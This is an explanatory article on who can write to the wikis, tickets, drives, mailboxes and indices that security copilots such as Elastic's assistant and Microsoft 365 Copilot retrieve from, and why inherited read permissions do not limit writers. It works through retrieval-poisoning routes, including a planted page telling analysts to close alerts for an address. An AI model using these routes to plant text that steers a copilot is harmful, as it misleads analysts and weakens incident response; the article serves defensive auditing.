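# Who can write to the sources a security copilot indexes

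## What a security copilot reads and what counts as writing to it

A security copilot is an AI assistant that helps security staff investigate and respond to incidents, using the organisation's own documents and data. An analyst who gets an alert about an unfamiliar server can ask it who owns the machine, whether the same thing happened last year and what the procedure is. The language model inside the product was not trained on any of that information, so other software first searches the organisation's wikis, ticket queues, shared drives and threat feeds (running lists of malicious addresses, files and techniques) and passes the model whatever looks relevant.

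Anyone who can change the texts a security copilot reads can change its answers. These people are hard to identify because a wiki has a list of editors, but text also gets in through groups, scripts, other systems and stolen passwords. A copilot may draw on a dozen such sources.

### From a question to an answer

AI Assistant for Security is a copilot from Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine. Elastic has deprecated it in favour of a newer product, Agent Builder, but it is a convenient example because the older design keeps its parts separate, which makes the path of a piece of text easy to follow.

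Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation. Elastic describes the steps in a post on custom knowledge sources for the assistant. When an analyst types a question, the assistant checks whether any of its knowledge sources is relevant and, if one is, searches it for matching content. The assistant then sends the question and the matches to the language model, which uses both to write its answer.

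The copilot retrieves passages by searching an *index*, which is a copy of text from its sources. A *source* is the system the text came from, such as a wiki or a ticket queue. Elastic's search can match meaning as well as exact words, so a question about phishing mail may bring up a page that uses the term "suspicious messages" instead.

Retrieval returns a small selection because, according to the same post, sending the model too much is expensive and works badly, and sending it incorrect content produces an incorrect response.

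Those two facts explain why one edited page can matter. Suppose an index holds 40,000 passages and the search returns five. An analyst asks whether traffic from a certain address is normal. Somebody has edited one page to say that the address is the company's own vulnerability scanner and that staff should close any alerts about it. If that passage is among the five, it makes up a fifth of what the model works from, and it may be the only part that mentions the address. The other 39,995 passages don't affect the answer, however sound they are. The person who edited the page also chose the wording, and a short page that uses the phrases an analyst would type has a good chance of ranking above a long policy document that mentions the subject once. How reliably a planted page is retrieved depends on the search method and on what else the index holds about the subject.

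### Who counts as a writer

A *principal* is anything that can hold a permission, whether a person, a group, a service account or an application. A *service account* is an account that only software uses. A *connector* is software that copies text, and often its read permissions, from a source into the index.

The *nominal writers* of a source are the principals an organisation believes can edit it, usually its named editors. The *effective writers* are all the principals that can cause text to appear there, directly or through groups, credentials, automations or other systems. For example, a wiki of incident procedures might have six named editors, who are its nominal writers. Its effective writers also include its administrators and a script that posts a summary to the wiki whenever a ticket closes. Since the summary repeats words from the ticket, everyone who can type into the ticket is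 an effective writer of the wiki too, though most of them will never have heard of the copilot.

The *write surface* is the set of effective writers across all the sources a copilot indexes. A person who can write to four of the sources counts once.

### The entries that a privilege protects

Elastic's assistant draws on a Knowledge Base made up of individual entries. Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base* says that private entries affect only the user who created them, while global entries affect everyone in the same space, a separate area within Kibana, the web interface to Elastic's products. Using the Knowledge Base requires the "Elastic AI Assistant: All" privilege, and editing global entries also requires "Allow Changes to Global Entries".

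The holders of that second privilege are the nominal writers. They can mark an entry as required knowledge, so that it accompanies every message to the assistant. A required global entry is included in every conversation in the space, whether or not a search would have returned it.

Ordinary users can add knowledge by telling the assistant to "remember" something in chat, and "always remember" makes the entry required. These entries are private to the user who made them, so the potential damage looks limited. Elastic's *Create a Knowledge Base Entry* shows that software can also add entries through a web request with an API key, a credential that lets a program act with set privileges.

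Some text reaches the assistant without anyone in the organisation entering it. Elastic ships the Knowledge Base with articles from its research group, Elastic Security Labs, current to 30 September 2024, so Elastic is one of the writers. The assistant also receives open and acknowledged alerts from the past 24 hours, highest risk score first. Elastic's stated default was the latest 500 alerts. Detection rules generate alerts from logged events, so an intruder whose activity triggers a rule has some influence over what the assistant sees, even if only by choosing a file name.

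### The entry that points to an index

An auditor could find most of the people who can write to the sources covered so far by listing everyone who holds a single privilege, but that doesn't work for index entries.

An entry can be a document, or it can name a whole Elasticsearch index. For an index entry, the editor specifies which fields to search, when the assistant should use the data, how to query it, and which fields to pass on. The entry can then stay unchanged for years, but as Elastic explains, the assistant gains access to new information when someone updates the index. The privilege on global entries controls who may point the assistant at an index, but it does not control who may write to that index. An administrator who reviews an index and approves the entry therefore also approves, in effect, anything added later.

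Elastic's suggestions for such indices include asset inventories, on-call rotas, vulnerability scans and threat intelligence reports. Each has its own set of authors, some of them programs. An editor who includes only the body text in the list of fields passed to the model leaves out any field that records the author, so the model can't weigh text by who wrote it.

Connectors are the usual way to keep an index populated. Elastic's *Content connectors* lists 32 of them and describes the result as a searchable, read-only replica of the original data. The replica is read-only for the analyst who searches it, but the connector has to write to it. In its setup instructions for Jira, Elastic has the operator create an API key with all privileges on the index and paste it into a configuration file. Anyone who can read that file can put text into the index without access to Jira.

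Text moves from source to index on a schedule, or when an administrator starts a sync by hand. Elastic's *Content syncs* describes two kinds. A full sync copies everything and deletes indexed documents that no longer exist in the source. An incremental sync passes on only what has changed, which for most connectors means comparing each document's identifier and timestamp with the indexed copy. Two awkward consequences follow:

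- If someone plants a page and an editor later deletes it from the source, the copy can live on. Incremental syncs fetch updates without deleting existing data, as the security edition of Elastic's *Content connectors* confirms, so the assistant can go on retrieving the page until the next full sync.
- If someone with the connector's key alters the indexed copy and leaves its timestamp alone, an incremental sync that compares timestamps will find nothing to correct. The original in Jira looks fine throughout.

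### Who stands at the far end of each route

**Jira.** The connector for Jira, Atlassian's ticket tracker, copies issues with their comments, custom fields and attachments, but it extracts no text from files over 8 MiB. Its project setting defaults to an asterisk, which selects all projects. With that default, the writers are anyone who can open an issue, comment on one or attach a file in any project the connector's account can read. This can include the marketing department's projects, even if the security team only wanted to index its incident tickets. An operator can narrow the selection with a list of projects or a query, for example on ticket status.

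**Slack.** The defaults are tighter here. Elastic copies messages only from public channels that the connector's bot has joined, goes back 180 days and skips attachments. The writers are the people and bots who can post in those channels. Someone has to invite the bot to each channel by hand, which adds that channel's members to the write surface without any change to the settings in Elastic. The Elastic administrator may not expect this. The bot can also be set to join every public channel automatically.

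**Google Drive.** Elastic's connector uses a service account and fetches every file and folder that account can reach. Sharing a folder with the account brings in everything below it, so anyone who can edit or add a file anywhere in that folder tree is a writer. Another setting, domain-wide delegation, covers shared and personal drives across the whole company, which makes nearly every employee with a Drive account a writer. With manual sharing, the connector picks up whatever people share with the service account, which has an address much like an email address. Elastic's instructions mention no check on who did the sharing, so whether a stranger who learned the address could get a document indexed would depend on Google's sharing controls.

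**Email.** The Gmail connector has the widest reach of the five routes. It fetches all messages of all users its service account can access, according to Elastic's documentation for version 8.19, which the company no longer updates. An option adds spam and deleted mail, so even messages caught by the spam filter are indexed. Rules can limit the sync, for example to mail from one sender. Without such a rule, anyone who has an employee's email address can write to the index by sending a message.

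**The web.** Elastic's crawler takes a domain, visits it on a recurring schedule and stores the pages. In the worked example, the operator blocks every path except those containing "threat-intelligence". This keeps out clutter, but a page's address is little evidence of who wrote it. Anyone who publishes on that site under a matching path writes to the index, and this may include visitors if the site accepts their contributions. None of these people needs an account with the organisation, and nobody inside it has to approve a page before the crawler stores it.

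An organisation that set up all five would still see a short list of privilege holders in Kibana. The list would correctly show who holds those privileges, but it would be of little use for estimating who could change the copilot's answers.

### What replaced the Knowledge Base

Agent Builder is now the default chat across Kibana, according to Elastic's *AI chat experiences*. It has no Knowledge Base, so it cannot read the old entries, and Elastic does not migrate them. The entries still exist, though, and Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant* says they become accessible again if a customer switches back. The switch is a single setting, which only users with the "Advanced Settings: All" privilege can change, according to Elastic's *Manage access to AI features*. Because switching back restores access to them, old global entries are worth deleting even after the move.

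The new product consists of agents, skills and tools. An agent is what the analyst chats with, a skill packages instructions and context for one kind of work, and a tool is a single action such as running a query, as Elastic explains. No part of this corresponds exactly to a Knowledge Base entry. Going by function, the nearest counterparts are these:

| In AI Assistant | Nearest counterpart in Agent Builder | Privilege to change it |
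|---|---|---|
| Global document entry | Reference content in a custom skill | Create and edit skills |
| Required entry | An agent's custom instructions, always in the model's context | Create and edit agents |
| Index entry | Index search tool | Create and edit custom tools |

The last row has the old problem and adds to it. According to Elastic's *Index search tools*, a tool's author can specify a wildcard pattern instead of a single index, for example one that matches every index whose name begins with "logs-myapp-". The pattern also covers matching indices created later, so anyone who can create one can become a writer. In a newer version of *Index search tools*, the tool picks only one matching index for each query. If it picks a small index, a planted page there competes only with the other pages in that index.

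A larger change is that nobody has to connect an index anymore. Under the old assistant, an index stayed out of the Knowledge Base until someone made an entry for it. Every agent in Agent Builder can call Elasticsearch directly, and Elastic runs those calls with the privileges of the person asking, so the agent can reach any index that person can read. The write surface therefore differs from one analyst to the next. It is largest for senior staff, who can read the most and whose decisions probably matter most.

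The built-in tools Elastic describes also retrieve comments on security cases, so anyone who can comment on a case counts as a writer. That includes the agent, which has a tool for adding comments.

Some of the new routes don't use an index. With Elastic's *Gmail connector* for Agent Builder, an agent searches a mailbox live with Gmail's search syntax, then opens individual messages. Elastic's *Slack (v2) connector*, still in preview, searches messages through Slack's own interface. Because these searches don't depend on a sync, an outsider's email can turn up as soon as it arrives, although a deleted one also drops out sooner than it would from an indexed copy. Agent Builder also accepts MCP tools, which connect an agent to outside servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and whoever runs such a server decides what text it returns.

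Other security copilots may admit fewer sources than Elastic's or check them more closely, but the connector pattern also appears in general workplace search. ServiceNow's *Google Drive external content connector*, updated in March 2026, does much the same job as Elastic's Drive connector but feeds the company's AI Search, which is not a security copilot. Administrators schedule crawls of eligible shared drives, and the connector indexes the files and attachments it finds. As with Elastic, anyone who can edit those files can write to the index. ServiceNow's crawl copies access permissions along with the content, while Elastic's connector does so only if an administrator turns that option on. Copied permissions allow read trimming, which removes any document the person asking is not allowed to read.

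## Why inheriting read permissions does not limit who can write

Read trimming limits a copilot's results to documents the user is allowed to read, so a copilot that searches everything won't show the payroll file to an intern. A vendor whose product trims results can fairly say that it respects the permissions a company already has. But those read permissions only determine whose questions a document can help answer, regardless of who wrote it.

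Microsoft 365 Copilot is a useful case because Microsoft publishes details of how it filters results by each user's read permissions. It is a general office assistant, so its rules may not apply to Microsoft's separate Security Copilot product.

### How Microsoft 365 Copilot filters results

When an employee prompts Copilot in Word, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the service through which Microsoft's products reach a customer's data. According to Microsoft, the search covers only emails, chats and documents that the signed-in employee has permission to see. Microsoft now calls the layer that gathers this material Work IQ, and says it also draws on meetings and connected business apps.

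Part of the search runs on the semantic index, which stores text as lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. As Microsoft describes it, the index has two levels. The tenant level covers the whole organisation (a tenant is one customer's walled-off part of Microsoft's cloud). It holds text files from SharePoint Online, Microsoft's service for intranet sites and shared files, and anything connectors bring in. The user level holds one person's mailbox and the documents they work with, such as files they have commented on or shared. Microsoft builds the index automatically, and customers can't turn it off.

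SharePoint files from across the organisation therefore sit in one index, and the trimming happens when somebody asks a question. Two colleagues who ask the same question may get different answers because Copilot can draw on different files for each of them.

Outside systems take more work because their items, such as Jira tickets, have no SharePoint permissions. According to Microsoft's training unit *Understand access controls and data security*, a connector retrieves the permissions from the outside system, builds an access control list for each item, and sends the list to the index with the item. The outside system still determines who can see each item, so the connector also has to keep the copied list up to date.

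Microsoft's *acl resource type* describes three fields for each entry in such a list: whether access is granted or denied, the type of identity (a user, a group, everyone), and the identifier of that user or group. No field records the right to edit, so a developer could not use the entry to carry over the list of people who can change a ticket.

An administrator can also choose not to restrict readers. Microsoft offers two settings for a connection, "Only people with access to this data source" and "Visible to everyone". The second lets any user in the organisation find any item the connector brings in, whatever its permissions in the original system.

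Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline that the company's engineers built for a customer with very sensitive files. The pipeline clearly shows where information about who can edit a file gets lost. For each file, it requests the permissions from Microsoft Graph, picks out the users and groups, and stores their identifiers in two index fields named allowedUsers and allowedGroups. When somebody searches, a filter compares those fields with the searcher's own identifier and group memberships.

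Each permission in the Microsoft Graph reply also has a list of roles, which can be read, write or owner, according to Microsoft's reference, *Permission resource type*. The published code doesn't store these roles. This is sensible for the engineers' purpose, because an editor and a reader are equally entitled to see the file. But it means nobody can work out from the index who could have written a passage.

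The two fields may not include every editor. Microsoft Graph lists people with access through a sharing link separately from people with direct permission, and the published code reads only the direct permissions. Someone with an editing link could change a file without appearing among its allowed users.

Microsoft adds new documents to Copilot's index daily if they are on a SharePoint site that two or more people can open. Updates to documents already in the index are added immediately. An edit to an existing page is therefore the fastest way for a false statement to reach an analyst, whether it is deliberate or accidental. Corrections are indexed just as quickly, but somebody has to notice the error first.

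Microsoft warns that permission changes on connector items may take up to 24 hours to show. It has since made more frequent updates possible, with general release in July 2026, according to its *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025). Faster updates help when someone loses the right to read, but they do much less about text people have already written. If a company takes away a contractor's right to edit, the text the contractor wrote last month stays until somebody removes it.

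### Counting the writers behind one person's answers

A little notation makes the gap between reading and writing exact. Let d be a document in the index, R(d) the set of people who can read it, and W(d) the set of its effective writers. For a user u, the people who can influence the copilot's answers are

E(u) = ⋃ W(d), over all d with u ∈ R(d).

To find E(u), go through the documents that u can read, list the effective writers of each one, and merge the lists.

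Trimming acts only on the condition u ∈ R(d), so it removes documents the user can't read from the union. This helps because a clerk whose copilot can't retrieve the incident notes can't be misled by them. But trimming leaves every W(d) unchanged. If 900 people can write to a document, all 900 remain in the union for anyone allowed to read it.

Take an invented company with 900 employees and three documents in the index:

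| Document | Readers | Effective writers |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday calendar | All 900 employees | 3 people in human resources |
| Incident runbook | The security team | 6 editors on the security team |
| Log of suspicious emails | Senior analysts | All 900 employees, through a reporting form |

A salesperson can read only the calendar, so three people can influence the copilot's answers to that salesperson. A junior analyst can also read the runbook, which makes nine. A senior analyst can read all three documents, and the number jumps to 900. (It isn't 909, because the other nine writers are employees too.)

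The log has the tightest read permissions of the three sources and by far the most writers. Employees who report an email can't open the log, but the form they fill in adds their words to it. Even if a connector copied the log's read permissions correctly, all 900 employees could still write to it.

The senior total depends on the third document, and would fall to at most 11 if two senior analysts kept the log by hand. For any set of documents, though, permission to read one more can add people to E(u) but can never remove anyone. So an analyst who can read everything a colleague can, and more, is exposed to at least as many writers as that colleague.

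E(u) lists people who could influence an answer, though many of them will never write anything that the copilot retrieves for u. It is still the right starting point for working out who would have to be honest, careful and in control of their own password for the answers to be safe.

The formula also makes it easier to judge a connector's settings. "Visible to everyone" adds the writers of the connector's documents to every employee's E(u), although nobody gains any right to edit. Under the status Microsoft calls "Deny all", an item is in the index but no user can view it, so after trimming it adds no writers to anyone's E(u). Once someone can read the item, its writers are included in that person's E(u).

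### Secrecy and integrity

Researchers working on military computers in the 1970s ran into the same problem and developed two separate models, the first of which dealt with secrecy. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) laid the mathematical foundations of this first model, now called the Bell–LaPadula model, in which every person and every file has a security level, such as Secret or Top Secret. A person may read a file only if its level is no higher than their own, and may write to a file only if its level is no lower than their own. These rules stop information from moving to a lower level, so somebody with Secret clearance can't copy a Secret file into an Unclassified one, even if they want to.

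The model permits writing upwards, so a person with no clearance may add text to a Top Secret file they cannot open. This does not compromise secrecy, because adding text to a file reveals none of its contents.

Even when secrecy rules work perfectly, they can leave a copilot exposed to many writers. Suppose an organisation has documents at every level, and everyone can read all documents at or below their own level and write to all documents at or above it. Then E(u), the set of people who can write to at least one document that user u can read, is everyone whose clearance is no higher than u's. For an analyst with the highest clearance, that is the whole organisation.

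Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, addresses sabotage, meaning improper changes to data or programs. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Nearly everyone should be able to read the database because many ordinary programs use it, but almost nobody should be able to change it because military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency.

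No single security level lets everyone read a database while allowing only trusted people to write to it. If the database is Unclassified, everyone can read it, but only people with the lowest clearance may write to it. If it is Top Secret, everyone may write to it, but hardly anyone may read it. Biba addressed this by giving each file a separate integrity level, based on how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it.

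The strict version of the Biba model reverses the secrecy rules. A person or program may read only files at or above their own integrity level, and may write only to files at or below it. Under these rules, E(u) shrinks to the people whose integrity level is at least as high as u's.

The report also proves that no chain of reading and writing can carry information from a less trusted file into a more trusted one. For example, a script could not copy ticket summaries into a more trusted wiki, because any level that lets it read the tickets is too low for it to write to the wiki.

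Enforcing secrecy does not also control who can write. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's work, explains that nobody can leak a secret without reading it first, but a person can introduce bad information without reading anything. A check on reading can therefore prevent a leak, but somebody who only wants to plant a false sentence may never trigger that check.

Even the secrecy rule that limits writing depends on what the writer can read. A 1976 wording, reproduced in Portland State University course slides (2008), applies the rule to someone who can observe one file and alter another at the same time. The employee who fills in the reporting form can't observe the log.

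Read trimming is weaker than Bell–LaPadula because it enforces only the condition on reading. An analyst who has read a restricted file can still paste a paragraph from it into a page that the whole company can open.

The MITRE report contains a counterargument. According to a footnote, a person who can be trusted not to give away information is unlikely to sabotage it, and the report suggests judging people's secrecy and integrity levels on much the same grounds. If that is right, a company that has vetted a document's readers has also done much of the work of vetting its writers.

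Inherited read permissions can help identify who can write when the writers are also readers, as they often are on SharePoint. Microsoft defines the write role there as including the ability to read, so a complete list of a file's readers includes everyone who holds that role. But the list can be far too long to show who the writers are. An intranet page that all 900 employees can read might have three editors or 900, and the copied list of readers would look the same in both cases. The list also omits people who write through a form or a script and can't read the result. ServiceNow has a setting that lets read rules narrow editing, but it takes effect in ServiceNow, before any copilot is involved.

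MITRE acknowledged that Biba's strict rules prevent people from reading many files they want to read. This would affect a security team more than most. Senior analysts want to search the log of suspicious emails precisely because it contains reports from people with no security training. MITRE also considered a low-water-mark rule, which lowers the reader's level instead of refusing access, and a looser "ring policy", which lets anyone read anything and restricts only direct changes.

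A company that tightly controls who can edit its runbooks but lets the copilot read everything else has adopted something close to the ring policy, probably without intending to. MITRE acknowledged that this policy stops untrusted people from changing trusted files directly but does not stop trusted people from acting on false information they read, so they have to check it themselves. A copilot makes that checking harder because the analyst sees a finished answer that may combine a guarded runbook with a stranger's report.

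Recent work on AI agents checks secrecy and integrity separately. *SPA* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that work through many requests, describes an earlier system called FIDES, which gives the model's current context one label for secrecy and another for integrity. FIDES derives both labels from everything the model has seen and blocks any action that would violate either policy.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) notes that an integrity label can be a set of users instead of "trusted" or "untrusted". A set of everyone who could have shaped a passage would be W(d), and merging the sets for the five or ten passages behind an answer would show who could have influenced that answer. The access entries that Microsoft's connectors copy list only readers, so they would not be enough to build such a label.

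### Getting text in front of the analyst

Inheriting read permissions limits which documents can directly influence an analyst through the copilot, but not who can write to those documents. Somebody who can edit 10,000 files has no direct influence on the analyst if the analyst can't open any of them.

Read permissions do impose a limit, which the formula includes as the condition u ∈ R(d). It excludes people who share no readable document with the analyst and can't create one. The number excluded depends on how hard it is to get a document through the analyst's permission filter. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), a security paper that used Microsoft 365 Copilot as its test case, considers an attacker who wants to corrupt what Copilot tells another employee of the same company. Colleagues usually share some files before any attack begins.

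Giving people permission to a SharePoint site gives them access to all its content, according to Microsoft's *Sharing and permissions in the SharePoint modern experience*. A new file on the site normally inherits the same readers. If at least two people can open the site, the daily indexing includes the file. The author doesn't have to share or send anything, or know that the analyst exists.

The inheritance rule keeps a file out of daily indexing if it is on a site that only one person can open, so private drafts are less of a problem than they might seem. But once a team shares a site, the rule no longer excludes any team member who can add files there.

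**Sharing links.** An editor can also bring in readers from outside the site. Microsoft distinguishes three kinds of link, and they differ in what has to happen before Copilot can use the file:

| Link | When the file becomes available to a reader's Copilot |
|---|---|
| Anyone | After the reader clicks the link |
| People in your organization | After the reader clicks it, or automatically in some cases |
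| Specific people | For every user and security group member on the link |

An employee who only creates a link for the whole organisation does not put the file into anybody's results, because colleagues normally have to click the link first. But if the employee sends the link to individual colleagues by Outlook email or Teams chat, the system redeems it for them automatically, up to a limit of 100 recipients. Many security teams would fit within that limit. Automatic redemption doesn't work for groups or for messages in Teams channels, so there each reader still has to click.

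"Specific people" links are the most cautious of the three link types for secrecy, because nobody else can use them. The risk to integrity is that they also give a sender the most direct way to get a file into an analyst's Copilot. The sender names the analyst, or a security group the analyst belongs to, and the file becomes available to Copilot for the people on the link. Microsoft doesn't mention any need for them to click the link first.

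The objection is weakest for email. A user's mailbox is part of the user-level index, and the recipient can read a message as soon as it arrives. As with Elastic's Gmail connector, E(u) therefore includes anyone whose mail gets through, even people outside the company. Microsoft doesn't support shared or delegated mailboxes in this index, so this applies to an analyst's own inbox but not to a team's shared one.

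In each of these cases the read permissions are correct. The author was entitled to share the file or send the message, the analyst is entitled to read it, and the filter correctly lets it through. None of this requires the analyst's agreement. People can be given read access to a document without knowing it, and most would have no reason to object if they did know.

How freely editors can share files depends on how the site is set up. University of Maine System's *How Should I Share Files in SharePoint*, a guide for staff and students, says that anyone who can create, edit or delete a file on a site can share it. Writers can therefore decide who else reads a file. However, Microsoft advises teaching the people who run a site to use the controls that restrict members from sharing.

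Microsoft's *The Next Generation of File & Folder Sharing* (2026) announces a single main link for each file, with the rollout due to finish by the end of November 2026. By default, the link is set to view and works only for people who have been added to the file. These defaults should reduce accidental oversharing, but they do little to stop a determined editor, who can still add people directly or widen the link to the whole organisation. Administrators can choose a site's default audience, but users can still broaden access where company policy allows it.

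Biba had already found the same weakness in access control lists on Multics, the operating system that his MITRE report was written for. Anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves or anyone else access to everything below it. He concluded that such lists give only limited protection against improper changes where users come and go quickly and share a lot of data.

The objection is strongest when a copilot searches only a few closed sites, members cannot share content, and the index contains no mailboxes. An outsider would then need a form, a script or a stolen account to reach the analyst. Even in that setup, turning off sharing only stops editors from adding new readers. Editors can still change the text of pages the analyst can already open.

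## Who can edit wikis, knowledge bases and shared drives

The incident runbook in the earlier example had six editors. On a real platform, the number of editors depends on group memberships, site settings and vendor defaults, so a site that lists six members may be open to edits from the whole company.

Edit rights work differently in SharePoint, Atlassian's Confluence wiki, ServiceNow's knowledge bases and Google's shared drives, but in all four, someone who runs a single site, space, knowledge base or drive can normally add writers without asking a central administrator. Three of them also have a default that can give edit rights to far more people than the team that maintains the content. The vendors document these defaults but don't report how many customers keep them, so an organisation has to check its own settings.

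### SharePoint

Microsoft lists three default groups for a SharePoint team site: Owners with Full Control, Members with Edit and Visitors with Read. According to Microsoft's *Understanding permission levels*, people with Edit permission can add, change and delete documents and whole lists, and can also delete earlier versions of a document. An investigator would look in those versions for the original wording of a page that someone had tampered with.

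People can become Members without anyone opening the site's settings. By default, each team site belongs to a Microsoft 365 group, which sometimes has a team in Microsoft Teams. Microsoft's *Admin center site permissions reference* says that everyone in that group or team automatically becomes a site member with edit rights. A manager who adds a colleague to a team just to chat therefore also lets that colleague edit the site's files. But someone an owner adds directly to the site's Members group does not join the Microsoft 365 group, so an auditor who exports only the Microsoft 365 group's list will miss them.

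Among group-connected sites, edit access is widest by default on those set to Public rather than Private, where Public means open to colleagues, not to the internet. On a Public site, a group called "Everyone except external users" also gets Edit permission. Every user an organisation adds joins this group automatically, and the group doesn't appear in the Microsoft 365 admin center. According to Microsoft, customers can't change the permission the group gets by default on these sites. If the 900-employee company keeps its incident procedures on a Public site with six listed members, all 900 employees can edit any page that inherits the site's permissions.

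The owners of the Microsoft 365 group can fix this by switching the site to Private. Microsoft confirms in a support article that this removes "Everyone except external users" from the Members group. But that broad group may still have access to a site labeled Private, because the switch only clears the default Members group. In the same article, Microsoft describes how to keep the broad group by adding it to a second SharePoint group with the same role.

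Microsoft's pages contradict each other on whether the broad group can be given permissions on a Private site. The guide to permission levels rules this out, while the page on default groups says people can add the group by hand. Given the support article's instructions, it is safer to assume that they can, and to check the site's permissions list.

If the broad group has its own entry in that list, an owner can remove it by following the steps in Dartmouth's *SharePoint and m365 Permission Update*. Dartmouth accepts broad sharing for things like department pages, as long as the owner has made a conscious decision about the data. For a site that a security copilot indexes, that decision should cover who can edit as well as who can read.

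Ordinary members can add people too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Sensitivity Labels Setting Controls SharePoint Site Sharing Permissions* (2022) describes three levels of sharing. Under the usual default for new sites, owners and members can share files, folders and the site itself. An administrator can run a command that limits sharing to owners, but the same command can't undo the change. A sensitivity label, which attaches security settings to a site, can set any of the three levels.

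A SharePoint file normally inherits its permissions from its library, which inherits them from the site. When a user shares the file with somebody who had no access, SharePoint stops the inheritance for that file. Tightening the site's permissions later won't affect the file, and a review of the site's groups won't show the extra editor. Site administrators can still reach every item, and anyone with Microsoft's global administrator role can manage all sites.

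Microsoft has been trying to reduce the use of the "Everyone except external users" (EEEU) group. Microsoft's *We will remove the EEEU sharing permission from root web* (2025) discourages using the group because of accidental oversharing, and announced its removal from the top level and default document library of users' OneDrives. Administrators can also hide the group from the sharing box with a documented command, but this may not stop people from using it. A forum thread, *External guests in O365 groups have access to people directory*, quotes Microsoft's description of a similar setting for the "Everyone" group, which people can still share with by typing its full name. A better starting point for eligible administrators, available since August 2026, is a Microsoft report that lists the individual items people have shared through either group.

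Cambridge University Information Services (2024) went further and, from 2 July 2024, stopped the people who run its SharePoint sites from choosing "Everyone" or "Everyone except external" when setting permissions. The university explained that its Microsoft 365 users included external guests, who would not normally count as members of the University. "Everyone" includes these guests. "Everyone except external" leaves out only people whom an administrator has explicitly added as external users, so it would presumably still include a visitor with an ordinary account.

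The Cambridge change did not apply to existing sites, so any site that had already given one of the groups edit rights would have kept those writers. The notice also covered only groups that somebody chooses by hand. On a Public group-connected site, the privacy setting gives the broad group its edit rights, so a university that wanted to prevent this would have to control that setting too. Cambridge and Microsoft both presented their changes as a way to limit who can see content. Removing a broad group reduces the number of writers only where the group could edit.

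### Confluence

Confluence divides a wiki into spaces, each with pages about a team or subject. Atlassian's *Confluence permissions structure* describes three levels of control. Global permissions apply across the wiki and determine, for example, which groups can create spaces. Space permissions determine who can view, add, edit and delete content in one space. Page restrictions limit who can view or edit a single page. A page has no restrictions by default, so everyone who can edit content in the space can edit it.

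Under Atlassian's older model, a space administrator grants individual permissions to each user or group. According to Atlassian's *Assign space permissions*, the "add pages" permission lets people create pages and also edit any existing page in the space, unless a page restriction stops them. A company that gave 200 engineers this permission so they could contribute notes would therefore also let them rewrite any unrestricted incident procedures stored there.

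The newer model replaces these ticks with four default roles:

| Role | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Viewer | View and comment on content |
| Collaborator | Create and edit content |
| Manager | Manage people and content |
| Admin | Manage everything in the space |

Even Viewers can add text to the copilot's index if its connector copies comments. Administrators can also define up to ten custom roles, and the newer model lists "Edit content" separately from "Create content", according to Atlassian's *What are Confluence's roles?*. However, a role must include the right to edit before it can include the right to create, as Atlassian's *Introducing more flexibility to the Confluence roles system* explains. A custom role therefore can't let the 200 engineers create content without also letting them edit existing content, so the procedures would still need page restrictions.

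Both models add permissions together. If P(u) is the set of permissions that user u ends up with in a space, D(u) the permissions someone gave that user directly, and G(g) the permissions of group g, then

P(u) = D(u) ∪ ⋃ G(g), over all groups g that contain u.

Confluence permissions are additive, so a person who loses their individual right to add pages can still add them if any of their groups has that right. Similarly, listing someone as a Viewer has no effect if everyone in Confluence is already a Collaborator. To remove a permission, an administrator has to find every way the person gets it, which is harder when groups contain other groups.

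Atlassian notes that space administrators without a wider administrative role have to rely on other administrators to create and edit groups. The number of people who can edit a space can therefore grow as members are added to those groups, even if the space's own settings stay the same.

Confluence gives broad access to new spaces by default. *Beware* (fonda, 2024) describes a digital agency whose clients used the same Confluence site as its staff. Confluence had given the group confluence-users, which normally includes everyone with access, the right to view, create and delete pages in new spaces. The agency found out when a client mentioned being able to see another client's space. Atlassian's support staff confirmed in the replies that Confluence adds its default access group to all new spaces, and that customers can change this.

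Other administrators replied that they had the same problem, including one who had edited around 70 spaces to remove the group and another who had more than 200 to fix. The thread isn't evidence of how common the problem is, because people with no complaint had little reason to post. The agency noticed the default because somebody could read too much. If every user had been an employee entitled to read the pages, the excess edit rights might have gone unnoticed for years.

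An administrator can choose a narrower default, but Atlassian's *Set default access for all new spaces created* calls it "a recommended starting point", not a hard limit. For example, if the default lets all Confluence users view new spaces but not edit them, the Manager of a space can later raise "All Confluence users" to Collaborator, which lets them all edit that space. Atlassian's *FAQ* says people can't grant permissions they don't have themselves, but Managers can edit, so they can give edit access to as many people as they like.

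Central administrators can widen access faster because they can add a user or group to every space in one operation, according to Atlassian's *Manage access to your Confluence site*. They can also remove access in bulk. Support staff advised one administrator to use bulk removal to take confluence-users out of all those spaces, and warned that the change can't be rolled back.

Confluence's move to roles could give many more people write access. New Confluence sites have used only roles since late 2025, according to Atlassian's *Announcement*, and Atlassian planned to start the general release in July 2026. Existing customers get a transition period during which their old permissions still apply, labeled "Custom access". When that period ends, Confluence gives a fallback role to everyone still on Custom access. Atlassian's *Roles central and planning your transition* names Collaborator as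 the default fallback, and Collaborators can edit.

Suppose the 900-employee company has a space under the old permissions where the security team can write and everyone else can only read. If nobody converts the space or changes the fallback role before the deadline, the readers become Collaborators. An administrator can avoid this by choosing Viewer as the fallback, but any editors still on Custom access would then lose the right to edit. Converting each group deliberately is better. Atlassian's *Custom access and how to transition to roles* describes a tool that shows administrators, before they apply a change, which users and groups would gain or lose permissions.

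Page restrictions are the most precise way to limit editing, and they suit a small set of incident procedures. But a space administrator can remove them, even from a page they can't open. Customers on Confluence's free plan can't customise permissions or restrictions.

An organisation can also let many people edit but check their changes before publication. In October 2026, Atlassian extended its approvals feature, then in open beta, so that it can require approval for every publication, including edits to existing pages. People with edit rights can then propose text, but an approver decides whether it goes live. Whether this protects the copilot depends on how carefully the approver reads. Atlassian said it would close the beta to new participants on 23 November, after which other companies would have to wait for the full release.

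Spaces that admit anonymous visitors need a separate check. Atlassian's *What are user classes?* explains that people who have not logged in start with a view-only role, but a space can raise them to Viewer or Collaborator. Anyone on the internet may then be able to write to a source the copilot reads. Administrators can prevent this by turning off anonymous access for the whole site. Atlassian acknowledged that, until a change in 2026, an individual space could turn it back on.

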